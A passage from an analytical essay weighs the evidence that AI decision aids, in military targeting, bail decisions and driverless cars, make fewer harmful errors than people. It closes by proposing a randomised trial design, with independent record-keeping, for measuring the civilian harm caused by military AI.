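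*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest military study, was published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July by Shereshevsky, with political scientist Michael Gross and cybersecurity researcher Ryan Shandler. It reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a close replica of a targeting system in military use. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong aversion to the software, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, but that more detailed information removed the gap. The study found no automation bias, though he warns that it is a single study with clear limitations.

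This is good evidence against assuming that soldiers will always defer to a machine, but the experiment measured willingness to strike, not whether the strike was right. The University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, presents the main question as whether personnel defer more to intelligence from AI or from people. If participants approved 90% of strikes proposed by officers and 80% of those proposed by software, the result would count as algorithm aversion even if they gave both little scrutiny and half of the strikes in each group should have been rejected.

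The finding about detailed information is hard to interpret for the same reason. An explanation that makes people trust the software more will prevent errors if the software is usually right, but if it is wrong and the explanation is merely persuasive, the same increase in approvals will kill more civilians. According to the abstract, people evaluated the software's recommendations more thoughtfully, which is encouraging, but they can think carefully about misleading evidence and still reach the wrong answer.

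### Cadets and wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues did score whether answers were correct. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, tried to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They had five practice rounds, then ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds. After each answer, most cadets received advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst and could then change their answer. The advice was right in half of the experimental conditions and wrong in the rest. In the easier rounds, all three identifying features were at least partly visible, so a cadet could check the advice against the picture.

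The comparison group was 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or younger with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the estimates adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI are 8.3% for cadets (4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%).

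Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The practice rounds suggest another explanation. The cadets averaged 77% correct and the public 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to the AI's, so following wrong advice is not necessarily a bias. Adjusting for practice scores helps, but it is a weak basis for comparing people who could do the task with people who mostly couldn't. The groups are also less comparable because AI became much more familiar in the three years between the surveys.

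The study reports algorithm aversion in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public, but these figures probably overstate distrust. The 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 trials should have involved AI advice. The analysis includes 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to include trials in which the cadet had already given the right answer and the AI agreed. Those cadets had nothing to change, but the measure would count them as having failed to follow correct advice. Kahn and colleagues note that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

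The cadets treated advice from an AI and from a person about equally. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. The Israeli personnel, by contrast, discounted the software's advice. The results may differ because identifying an aircraft is a much smaller decision than approving a strike that will kill bystanders.

| Study | Comparison | What it scored | Does it test AI against no AI? |
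|---|---|---|---|
| Dobos and colleagues | Correct, incorrect and no labels | Whether the decision to shoot was right | Yes |
| *Black Box Warfare* | AI advice and human advice | Willingness to approve a strike | No |
| Kahn and colleagues | Right and wrong advice, from an AI or a person | Whether people followed the advice, and whether it was right | Not for final answers, because people without advice had no chance to revise |

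Only the Australian experiment directly tests the comparative claim, and it is the smallest of the three.

All three also study individuals deciding for themselves. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army could order its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and that the order, rather than any bias in the staff, would then cause the resulting errors. Israeli officers described something similar when they said the army let them act on Lavender's list without examining the evidence. An officer who distrusts software in an experiment may still follow it under such an order.

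### Maven against human analysts

In Pentagon figures from 2024, Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly and human analysts 84%. The software has changed so much since then that these figures should not be used as estimates of its accuracy in the 2026 war with Iran. Kahn and colleagues, writing during that war, describe Maven's contribution in terms of speed and staffing, neither of which measures accuracy.

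A single accuracy figure also combines errors with very different consequences. If the software overlooks a tank, the attacker may lose an opportunity, but if it labels a bus as a tank, the passengers may die. Two systems could both score 60%, one because it misses vehicles and the other because it reports vehicles that aren't there.

More importantly, these figures compare software alone with people alone, while armies use the two together. The accuracy of the combination depends on when people follow the software:

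```
accuracy with AI =
    accuracy alone
    + (person wrong × AI right × correct advice followed)
    − (person right × AI wrong × wrong advice followed)
```

Software that is much less accurate than its users can still help them slightly, but only if they are good at spotting its mistakes. For example, analysts might be right 84% of the time and their software 60% of the time, with unrelated mistakes. If the analysts follow half of the software's advice when it contradicts them, regardless of whether it is right, they gain 4.8 percentage points and lose 16.8, so their accuracy falls to 72%. If they follow half of the correct advice but only a tenth of the wrong advice, they gain 4.8 points and lose 3.4, so their accuracy rises to about 85%. The potential gain shrinks if people and software tend to make the same mistakes, for example because both rely on the same outdated database.

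### Outcomes that nobody observes

Outside a laboratory, researchers don't set the right answer in advance, and the decision itself often determines whether anyone learns it. If a commander refuses a strike on a house, investigators may never find out whether the refusal saved a family or let a rocket crew escape. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem because the outcomes, or labels, are known only for cases decided in a particular way.

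Counting errors only among the strikes that went ahead can hide both the benefits and the drawbacks of AI. Casualty records will not show that a commander spared a school because of a correct alert, or a missile launcher because of a false one.

Courts have the same problem. After an arrest, a judge may release someone without a deposit or require cash bail. The court can see whether the police rearrest someone the judge released, but if the judge sets bail and the person stays in jail, nobody can see what they would have done if released. If a judge jailed everyone, there would be no rearrests, and nobody could tell which detentions were unnecessary.

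### The Dane County trial

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, avoided part of this problem by running a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. They tested the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for people who have just been arrested. The score uses age and nine factors from criminal history to estimate the risk of missing a court date, of new crime and of new violent crime. A fixed formula then recommends either cash bail or release on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. This system is far simpler than targeting software, but it also makes recommendations to a person, in this case a judge, who makes the final decision.

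The trial randomised whether the judge saw the score in each case. The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial, so the results are interim. The judge decided 943 cases without the score and 948 with it.

The score did influence the judge, whose agreement with its recommendation rose from 70% to 76%. But the judge set cash bail about as often, in 25% of cases without the score and 26% with it. The score seems to have affected who had to post bail more than how many people did.

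To find out whether these decisions were better, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of error: releasing someone whom the police then arrest for a new crime, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble if released. Only the first can be observed, but randomisation makes it possible to calculate the change in the second. Because chance decided which cases came with a score, the two groups should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge releases more of these people in one group, the judge must have required cash bail from fewer of them.

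For example, suppose each group had 1,000 people.

| | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Released and rearrested | 150 | 130 |
| Released and not rearrested | 600 | 610 |
| Given cash bail | 250 | 260 |
| Given bail unnecessarily | unknown | 10 fewer than without the score |

Nobody knows how many of the 250 people who had to post bail when the judge decided alone would have stayed out of trouble if released. But with the score, the judge released ten more people who stayed out of trouble, so ten fewer had to post bail unnecessarily. Mistaken releases also fell by 20. The score therefore prevented 30 errors per 1,000 people, although the total number of errors in each group is unknown.

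The calculation depends on two further assumptions. The arrested person must not know whether the judge saw the score, because knowing might change how they behave after release. The judge's decision in one case must not depend on whether earlier cases included a score. A judge who sees the score in half of all cases could learn to anticipate it in the others, making the two groups look more alike than they should. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to reduce this risk, and cite earlier evidence consistent with the assumption.

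In the real data, seeing the score did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions, or either kind of error. An earlier version, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), found the same for missed court dates and violent crime, and described the estimates as relatively precise. But with about 945 cases in each group, the margin of error for the change in the share of wrong decisions is roughly seven percentage points either way, before statistical adjustments that would narrow it somewhat. The trial can rule out a large improvement, but not a reduction of a few errors per hundred decisions, which would matter to a county that handles thousands of arrests.

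### The score without the judge

The trial had no group in which decisions were based on the score alone, but the score's recommendation was available for every case. The judge's decision and the recommendation produce the same errors when they agree, so a comparison needs only the cases in which they differ. Without seeing the score, the judge released 195 people for whom the recommendation was bail, and set bail for 89 people for whom it was release.

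The outcomes of the 195 are known. Suppose 140 of them stayed out of trouble and the police rearrested 55. Following the score alone would then have added 140 errors to the judge's total and removed 55, for a net increase of 85. Nobody knows what the other 89 would have done if released. If all of them would have stayed out of trouble, following the score would have removed another 89 errors, leaving the total four lower than the judge's. If the police would have rearrested all of them, it would have added 89, leaving the total 174 higher. The true difference lies between those limits. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range by using information from both groups, since the judge released some similar people when the score was visible.

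Even with this uncertainty, they found that the score alone would have required unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judge did. For non-white arrestees, its overall error rate for new crime was also significantly higher. The 2024 version found a higher overall error rate for violent crime. Llama 3, an open language model given the same information, was also harsher than the judge. It is an old model by 2026 standards, so its result is weak evidence of what current models could do.

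The comparison also depends on how much worse one error is than the other. For new crime, the evidence clearly favours the judge over the score if an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken release. For violent crime, the threshold is 0.35. Below these values, the data are inconclusive. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried weights from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the evidence clearly favoured the score. Armies face a similar choice when they compare killing a civilian with letting a fighter go, and a claim that AI makes "fewer errors" doesn't show how much weight each kind of error was given.

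Their method also defines a correct decision narrowly, considering only what would happen if the person were released without bail. If someone posts bail and then commits a crime they would also have committed without it, the method counts the bail order as correct even though it did not prevent the crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that judging a decision by what would happen both with and without bail would require stronger assumptions.

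### Rearrest is not the same as crime

The trial's outcome data come from the justice system, and Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the outcome sometimes as committing a new crime and sometimes as rearrest. The two differ because many crimes never lead to an arrest and the police sometimes arrest innocent people. Releasing someone who then burgles a house without being caught counts as a correct decision, and releasing someone who is later arrested for a crime they didn't commit counts as a mistake.

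Randomisation removes much of this problem. If the police don't know whether the judge saw a score, they have no reason to pursue one group harder than the other. In war, however, an AI system can affect both who is killed and how carefully people count the deaths.

But unequal recording can bias the comparison again if the score changes who is released. Suppose 40% of released people commit a crime in each of two neighbourhoods, and the police arrest half of the offenders in the first and a quarter in the second. Releasing 100 people then leads to 20 rearrests in the first neighbourhood and 10 in the second. If the judge uses the score and releases people from the second neighbourhood instead of the first, rearrests fall by half but crime stays the same.

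The score predicts future arrests partly from a person's criminal record, which itself depends on earlier policing. Someone from a heavily policed neighbourhood may therefore get a higher score and also be more likely to be arrested, which would count as a correct prediction. Israeli intelligence staff faced a related problem when they checked Lavender against labels they had set themselves. Missed court dates are a better measure in this respect, because a court can record them without relying on the police.

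### From bail to targeting

In principle, an army could use the same method for strikes by deciding at random which proposed targets came with AI advice and recording what commanders did. The two groups should contain the same share of real military targets. If commanders with AI advice struck more of the real targets, they must have refused fewer, so investigators could calculate the change in wrongly refused strikes without knowing whether any particular refusal was wrong.

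They would still need reliable records of what each strike hit. A court usually learns when the police rearrest someone, but the coalition in Iraq and Syria missed most of the civilian deaths that investigators later found. If AI also changed which errors were discovered, randomising the advice would not correct the records.

The method also requires the list of proposed targets to be the same with and without AI. That is reasonable in a courtroom, because the risk score doesn't decide whom the police arrest. But Maven and the Gospel help to find targets as well as assess them. If software adds 500 houses to a list of 100, an experiment on the advice that accompanies those 600 proposals could show that the advice reduces errors per decision. The experiment would still miss every death in a house that nobody would have proposed without the software.

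## Driverless cars: a comparison with outside records

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a taxi service in cars with nobody in the driver's seat. Its software makes the driving decisions instead of advising a person, though staff can assist a car remotely. The claim that AI makes fewer harmful errors than people is easier to check here than in war, because millions of people drive the same streets, and the police and insurers keep records that Waymo doesn't control.

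On its safety data page, Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human baseline of 3.77. That is about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Three crashes killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the expected 58. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

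Because the count is only three crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%, assuming the expected 58 is right. The count could also rise, because Waymo relies on police reports to classify crashes as serious and marks a case "unknown" until it gets the report.

### How Waymo builds the human baseline

Waymo starts with state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, so the 82% applies to ordinary streets. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense parts of a city. Driving late at night is riskier, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the mileage estimates are annual averages.

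The baseline counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, involving 3.3 vehicles. A robotaxi that crashed as often as the average car would look over 70% worse if compared with the 1.9 figure.

The baseline also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and people in old cars. This makes it the right comparison for estimating what happens when Waymo replaces average driving, but it doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Waymo says it lacks the data to build a baseline of such drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober or drunk.

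### Crashes that nobody reports

Waymo has to report even minor injuries, while human drivers often don't call the police. The federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that the police never hear of 32% of injury crashes. The recording rate for human drivers is therefore 68%, and Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68 to estimate the true rate:

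```
corrected human rate = 2.56 ÷ 0.68 = 3.77 injury crashes per million miles
```

The size of the reduction depends on this estimate.

| Share of human injury crashes that go unreported | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no correction) | 2.56 | 74% |
| 20% | 3.20 | 79% |
| 32% (Waymo's figure) | 3.77 | 82% |
| 50% | 5.13 | 87% |

The right share is uncertain, and Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit every city. But the correction accounts for only eight of the 82 percentage points. Waymo's cars would be no safer than even the uncorrected baseline only if the company had left out more than 500 injury crashes, nearly three for each one it reported. Many of the people hurt in those crashes would have called the police, a lawyer or a journalist.

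Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries. Few of these crashes go unrecorded, because someone usually calls an ambulance. The correction would also matter less because the reduction is already large. If the police had also missed 32% of serious crashes involving human drivers, the expected number would rise from 58 to 85, but the reduction would rise only from 94.8% to 96.5%.

### An insurers' institute checks the claim

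The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, left out the robotaxi crashes that a person would not have reported, instead of adding the crashes that people fail to report. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one.

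Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so a simple comparison would suggest that Waymo's cars crashed 83% more often. Teoh and colleagues judged that only 64 of the 372 were, or might have been, serious enough to report to police. Counting only those lowers Waymo's rate to 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate. Injury crashes were 81% less common.

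Reading crash descriptions is subjective, and some were vague or partly redacted. As a check, the researchers looked for signs of police involvement and found them in 16% of the crashes they had left out of their count. At that rate, they left out about 50 Waymo crashes that the police knew about. Even if all 50 were counted, Waymo's crash rate would still be 44% below the human rate.

The types of crash also suggest that the difference is real. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Better driving should produce this gap, because drivers have more control over whether they hit the car in front than over whether the car behind hits them. If Waymo's advantage came mostly from missing reports, there would be no obvious reason for the two figures to differ so much.

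The choice of baseline matters most in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there than human drivers. Their comparison included drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo's cars drove mainly in the city itself. Their human rate for injury crashes was 1.27 per million miles, while the human rate on Waymo's page is 6.71. Removing the correction for unreported crashes lowers the rate on Waymo's page only to 4.56, so most of the gap must come from other choices, probably mainly the area covered.

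Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 would be a 47% reduction from the IIHS baseline, instead of the 90% Waymo reports. The 47% figure is almost certainly too low, because it compares city driving with suburban driving and doesn't correct for human underreporting. But the gap means that the area a baseline covers deserves more scrutiny than the 32% correction.

### Empty cars and harm without a crash

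About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty. An empty car has no passenger to injure, which lowers the injury rate even if the software drives no better. Six of the 31 crashes with empty cars may have hurt someone, compared with 15 of the 33 with passengers. If the empty cars had carried passengers and their crashes had caused injuries at the same rate as the other 33, about 29 crashes may have hurt someone instead of 21. Waymo's reduction relative to human drivers would then fall from 75% to 66%, counting crashes of unknown severity as injuries for both.

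Teoh and colleagues point out that fewer people at risk may be a real benefit, but that robotaxis could cancel some of it by adding traffic. Suppose a robotaxi drives three empty miles to reach a passenger, then carries them five miles. At Waymo's published rates, those eight miles would carry 72% less risk of an injury crash than five miles in an average car, compared with 82% less if there were no empty miles. Similarly, if software increases the number of strikes, a drop in deaths per strike may not bring an equal drop in total deaths.

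Crash rates also exclude harm that involves no collision. The US Department of Transportation has urged developers to stop driverless cars from interfering with police, fire engines and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. If a stationary robotaxi delays an ambulance and the patient dies, the death would not appear in Waymo's injury figures or the IIHS study.

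### Insurance claims

Insurance claims are another record of harm, and the people who file them have money at stake. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. The study found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than among drivers in general. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison was with drivers of the newest cars, so better brakes and other modern equipment explain little of the difference.

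This study is not independent of Waymo, which published it in 2024 and describes it as Swiss Re's work "in collaboration with Waymo". Swiss Re is a reinsurer, meaning it insures other insurers. Four of the study's six authors also wrote Waymo's crash studies.

The claims also measure something slightly different from crashes, because people make liability claims against a driver they hold at least partly responsible. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was or may have been the main contributor in only 10 of its 64 police-reportable crashes. Since many crashes involving Waymo are another driver's fault, a 92% reduction in injury claims could be consistent with a smaller reduction in injury crashes.

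The IIHS study is more independent, though not completely. Teoh and Kidd helped write a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers, and the institute's chief research officer praises Waymo's openness on the company's page. These ties matter less because the crash reports are public and other researchers can repeat the work. In *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Waymo told Claims Journal that the results supported its own earlier finding of 79% fewer injury crashes over 56.7 million miles.

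However, all these studies rely on mileage that Waymo supplied. If Waymo overstated its miles, every rate would be too low. But it would have had to report about three times its true mileage to produce the whole 68% reduction in the IIHS study.

### Tesla's figures

Tesla's long-running quarterly safety figures are much weaker evidence. Tesla compared the average distance its cars travelled between crashes on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, with a national average for all cars. It counted only crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed. The national average came from police-reported crashes, and airbags don't deploy in many of those.

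The mismatch alone can create a large difference. Human drivers in the IIHS study had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, while Waymo's human baseline is 1.61 crashes with an airbag deployment per million miles. The areas and years differ somewhat, but if a company compared only its system's airbag crashes with all police-reported human crashes, a system exactly as safe as these drivers would look about 60% safer.

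People also used Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Suppose human drivers have one crash per million miles on highways and four on city streets. If they do 30% of their driving on highways, their overall rate is 3.1. A system that is no safer on either kind of road but does 90% of its driving on highways has a rate of 1.3, which looks like a 58% reduction.

Autopilot also had a supervisor, the Tesla driver, who could take over when the road became difficult. The crash rate therefore reflected the driver and the software together, and the hardest miles might count as manual driving. Having a supervisor makes Autopilot more like an AI decision aid than Waymo's software is. But a fair test of the combination would compare it with the same kinds of driver, in similar cars on the same roads, without Autopilot.

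Crash records can also be incomplete. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that makers of driver-assistance systems may never learn of a crash in a privately owned car. A company whose cars send back more data may therefore report more crashes, just as a military force that investigates more strikes records more deaths.

### Cruise's missing account

Companies can comply only partly with a reporting rule, as Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, did after a crash in San Francisco. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, and Cruise took its driverless cars off the road. In 2024 it accepted a consent order from NHTSA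 for failing to report the crash fully.

A count of injury crashes would have included this one whether or not Cruise mentioned the dragging. But the company left out how its car had behaved after the first impact, which investigators needed to know to judge the software. Similarly, outsiders could count the dead in Minab, but the military held the records of the decision. In San Francisco, though, the regulators could demand the video and stop the service within weeks.

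According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Chen and Shladover (2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco for driverless Cruise cars, driverless Waymo cars, supervised robotaxis and Uber drivers. Teoh and colleagues calculated a rate only for Waymo because they had no mileage for the other companies. Even without mileage, researchers can compare a company's crashes by type, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for every company that files federal reports. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, found Waymo's largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections, so these should also make up a smaller share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' crashes. But a smaller share could also mean that other crashes had increased. If 10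 of a company's 100 crashes happen at intersections, compared with 40 out of 100 for human drivers, its cars may be much safer at intersections or much worse everywhere else.

### What companies must report

NHTSA introduced its crash-reporting order in 2021, and the current version took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers crashes on public roads if the driverless system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies must report a crash within five days of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or a car struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. They report less serious crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if their car struck something.

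Earlier versions included much smaller incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. The 2025 change brings the reports closer to what human drivers tell the police, but it also means the number of reported crashes could fall in mid-2025 even if no car drives better. Waymo (2025) flagged the change in the release notes for its data.

The new criteria may also leave a small gap in the injury figures. If another driver bumps a stationary robotaxi, causing $500 of damage and a sore neck that needs no hospital visit, the crash seems to meet none of the conditions. Waymo's page still says that companies must report every crash with an alleged injury. Probably few crashes fall into this gap, since robotaxis carry expensive sensors and even a light impact can cause more than $1,000 of damage. Any that do would lower Waymo's recording rate and make its cars look safer.

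In a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA kept the order in this form after considering 14 public comments. It declined to require companies to report mileage, because it uses the order to detect defects and did not design it for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It also declined to require independent verification, which it said would delay reports and add to companies' work. Instead, it checks police reports, news stories and complaints for crashes missing from companies' reports.

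NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. The federal regulatory agenda, published by the Office of Management and Budget, also lists a plan to test driverless systems and develop measures for tracking their safety. For now, the best available comparison depends on one company's choice to publish its mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying the present system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion.

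### Which of these conditions war lacks

| What the comparison needs | Driverless cars | War |
|---|---|---|
| A denominator for decisions made with AI | Waymo publishes its miles by city | Forces publish some strike totals but rarely disclose which strikes used AI |
| Mandatory reports of harm | Companies must report crashes within days or weeks, including disputed ones | The Pentagon reports yearly to Congress on civilian casualties, after its own staff have judged the allegations |
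| Records from someone else | Police, hospitals and insurers | Casualty recorders and local officials, who have no access to the strike log |
| Victims who can complain | They can call the police, claim on insurance or sue | They may be dead or displaced, or have no way to reach the force |
| A similar human baseline | People driving in the same cities in the same years | Often an earlier period with different rules and targets |

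The separate records matter most because they let a researcher notice if a company leaves out many injuries, and they provide the data on human drivers needed for the comparison. Mandatory reporting would be less effective without them, since a company could omit a crash with little risk of discovery. In Iraq and Syria, journalists and aid groups had to create the separate record themselves.

A crash is also easier to classify than a death in war. Waymo's headline figures include a crash even if Waymo and the police disagree about who caused it. Even with complete strike logs and a full list of the dead, investigators in Gaza or Somalia could not count harmful errors until they had decided whether each person killed was a fighter and whether the attacker had judged the death acceptable in advance.

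## Designing a comparison that neither side controls

An armed force can randomise which planning cells, the teams that propose and plan strikes, get an AI decision aid. Randomising only the advice on a fixed list of targets would miss deaths at targets that only the software would have found. If cells with the aid strike more houses than cells without it, the comparison includes the civilians killed in those houses.

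No armed force has published a trial like this, and military software often goes into use without one. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, cites research showing that few models of battles or campaigns, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated.

### Fixing the claim in advance

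Before the trial, the force writes down its claim and gives it to a custodian, an organisation outside the chain of command that will later hold both sides' records. The claim might be that a smaller share of strikes will harm civilians when cells have the aid. A strike counts as harmful if it kills or injures at least one civilian. All weapons fired at one site within an hour count as one strike, so that the force cannot lower its rate by counting two bombs on the same house as two strikes.

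The force also needs written rules for hard cases. It might count people of unknown status as civilians in the main result and as fighters in a second result. The force sets the end date in advance and agrees to publish the results, whatever they are, so that it can't end the trial early after a good month.

An aid can lower the share of strikes that are harmful while raising their total, so the trial should also count harmful strikes and civilian deaths per cell per week.

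To separate errors from accepted harm, planners record before each strike how many civilians they expect it to harm. If they expected none and the strike killed four, they were probably wrong about who was there. Lewis and Ilachinski note that militaries don't use real outcomes to correct their models for estimating this harm, so the records would be useful even if the trial found no difference.

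### Staggered introduction

A force can rarely install new software everywhere on one day. If it chooses at random which cells get the aid first, it can compare cells that have the aid with those still waiting for it.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | No aid | Aid | Aid | Aid | Aid |
| Group B | No aid | No aid | Aid | Aid | Aid |
| Group C | No aid | No aid | No aid | Aid | Aid |
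| Group D | No aid | No aid | No aid | No aid | Aid |

In months 2 to 4, analysts can compare cells that have the aid with cells still waiting for it. If the government loosens the rules of engagement in month 3, the change affects every group at once, so analysts won't mistake it for an effect of the software. In Somalia, the new rules and Maven arrived in the same year, and no group of cells worked under the new rules without Maven.

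Analysts classify each strike by the schedule, regardless of what the officers involved say about the software. If group B is due to get the aid in month 3, all its strikes from then on count as strikes with the aid. This prevents an officer from improving the figures by reporting that a disastrous strike didn't use it. However, the measured effect will be too small if some cells ignore the aid, or if cells still waiting for it receive targets identified with it.

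Maven is already too widespread for this, because it supported almost all of the US strikes in Iran. Central Command could still stagger the rollout of new features, such as the checks that Palantir added after Minab. That trial would show whether the checks reduce the harm from using Maven, but not whether Maven does less harm than people working alone.

### What to log, including refusals

In *Leveraging Data to Reduce Civilian Harm during Military Operations in Populated Areas*, a report from the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, Figueiredo and Lewis (2025) suggest that for each strike a force should record the weapon, the type of target, the circumstances of the attack, the infrastructure affected and the civilian harm expected beforehand. Their list does not include the use of AI.

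The log needs separate entries for whether software found the target, labelled it, ranked it, chose the weapon or estimated the harm, because a yes-or-no entry for AI would hide these differences. At Barisha, for example, Maven reportedly only detected the vehicle. The log should also keep what the software displayed. In *Measuring the Machines that Kill*, Van Roo warns that a language model can turn old records into a confidently worded paragraph that leaves out their age. Van Roo runs a company that sells AI to the military and has no evidence that this happened at Minab, but nobody could check for such an error if the log kept only the final decision.

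It should also record who approved the strike and how long they spent on it. Figueiredo and Lewis describe how a casualty-tracking group in Ukraine's armed forces found that certain mortars caused a disproportionate number of civilian casualties. Part of the reason was that officers needed less senior approval to fire them than to fire other artillery, so the army raised the level required. Without the approval records, the group might have blamed only the mortars. An AI aid could look dangerous for the same reason if junior officers could approve its targets.

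The log must cover every proposal, including those nobody carried out. Suppose cells without the aid refuse 20% of proposed strikes and cells with it refuse 5%. The software may be proposing better targets, or the staff may have stopped checking them. Nobody can observe what a refused strike would have done, which is the selective labels problem again. But separate analysts can use later images to check a random sample of refusals and see whether each building was a school or a barracks.

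### Linking the records and judging the harm

Casualty recorders and the force each give their records to the custodian before seeing the other's. The force deposits its strike log every day, usually before anyone has made an allegation. Recorders deposit the place, time and evidence for each reported death. The custodian matches the two sets of records and publishes only totals, so recorders don't learn the details of the log and the force doesn't learn the names of witnesses.

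Matching is easier if both sides describe places in the same way. Figueiredo and Lewis recommend a common template, with coordinates in a standard format, for telling militaries where humanitarian organisations are. The same format would work for recording the locations of strikes and deaths. The custodian must also fix the matching distance in advance, because a narrow limit would miss real matches and a wide one would link the force's strikes to deaths caused by other parties' bombs.

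Investigators should examine a random sample of strikes for which neither side has recorded any harm, as well as strikes that draw complaints, because an AI aid may affect which deaths come to light. They should put the same effort into both comparison groups. The random sample is the only part of the design that measures how much harm the ordinary records miss.

The assessors who judge each case should not know whether the cell had the aid. The custodian removes software labels and screenshots from the file before the assessors decide whether the strike harmed civilians. They record that judgement before they see the planning file and consider whether the harm was an error. They may still guess whether the cell had the aid from the type of target or the pace of strikes that day. To check, the custodian can ask them to guess. If the cell had the aid in half the cases and the assessors guess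 correctly much more than half the time, the concealment has failed.

### How many strikes a trial needs

Suppose 10% of strikes harm civilians without the aid, and the force hopes to cut that by a quarter, to 7.5%. The standard sample-size formula gives the number of strikes each group needs for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the reduction is real.

```
strikes per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²
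                  = 7.85 × (0.090 + 0.069) ÷ 0.025²
                  ≈ 2,000
```

Here p₁ is the share of strikes that are harmful without the aid, and p₂ is the share with it. The trial needs about 4,000 strikes in total, and more if harm is rarer.

| Harmful share without the aid | With the aid | Strikes needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 900 |
| 10% | 7.5% | 2,000 |
| 5% | 3.75% | 4,200 |
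| 1% | 0.75% | 21,800 |

A trial therefore needs more strikes when records are incomplete, even if the gaps don't bias the result. If 10% of strikes in one group and 7.5% in the other harm civilians, but the records capture only half of these cases in each group, analysts compare 5% with 3.75% and need more than twice as many strikes to detect the difference.

These figures assume that strikes are independent, but those planned by the same cell tend to be alike. If each cell plans 200 strikes and the cells' true rates typically differ from the average by three percentage points, a simple comparison between cells would need about 6,000 strikes in each group, or 30 cells per group. Staggered introduction avoids part of this increase because it also compares each cell with its own earlier record.

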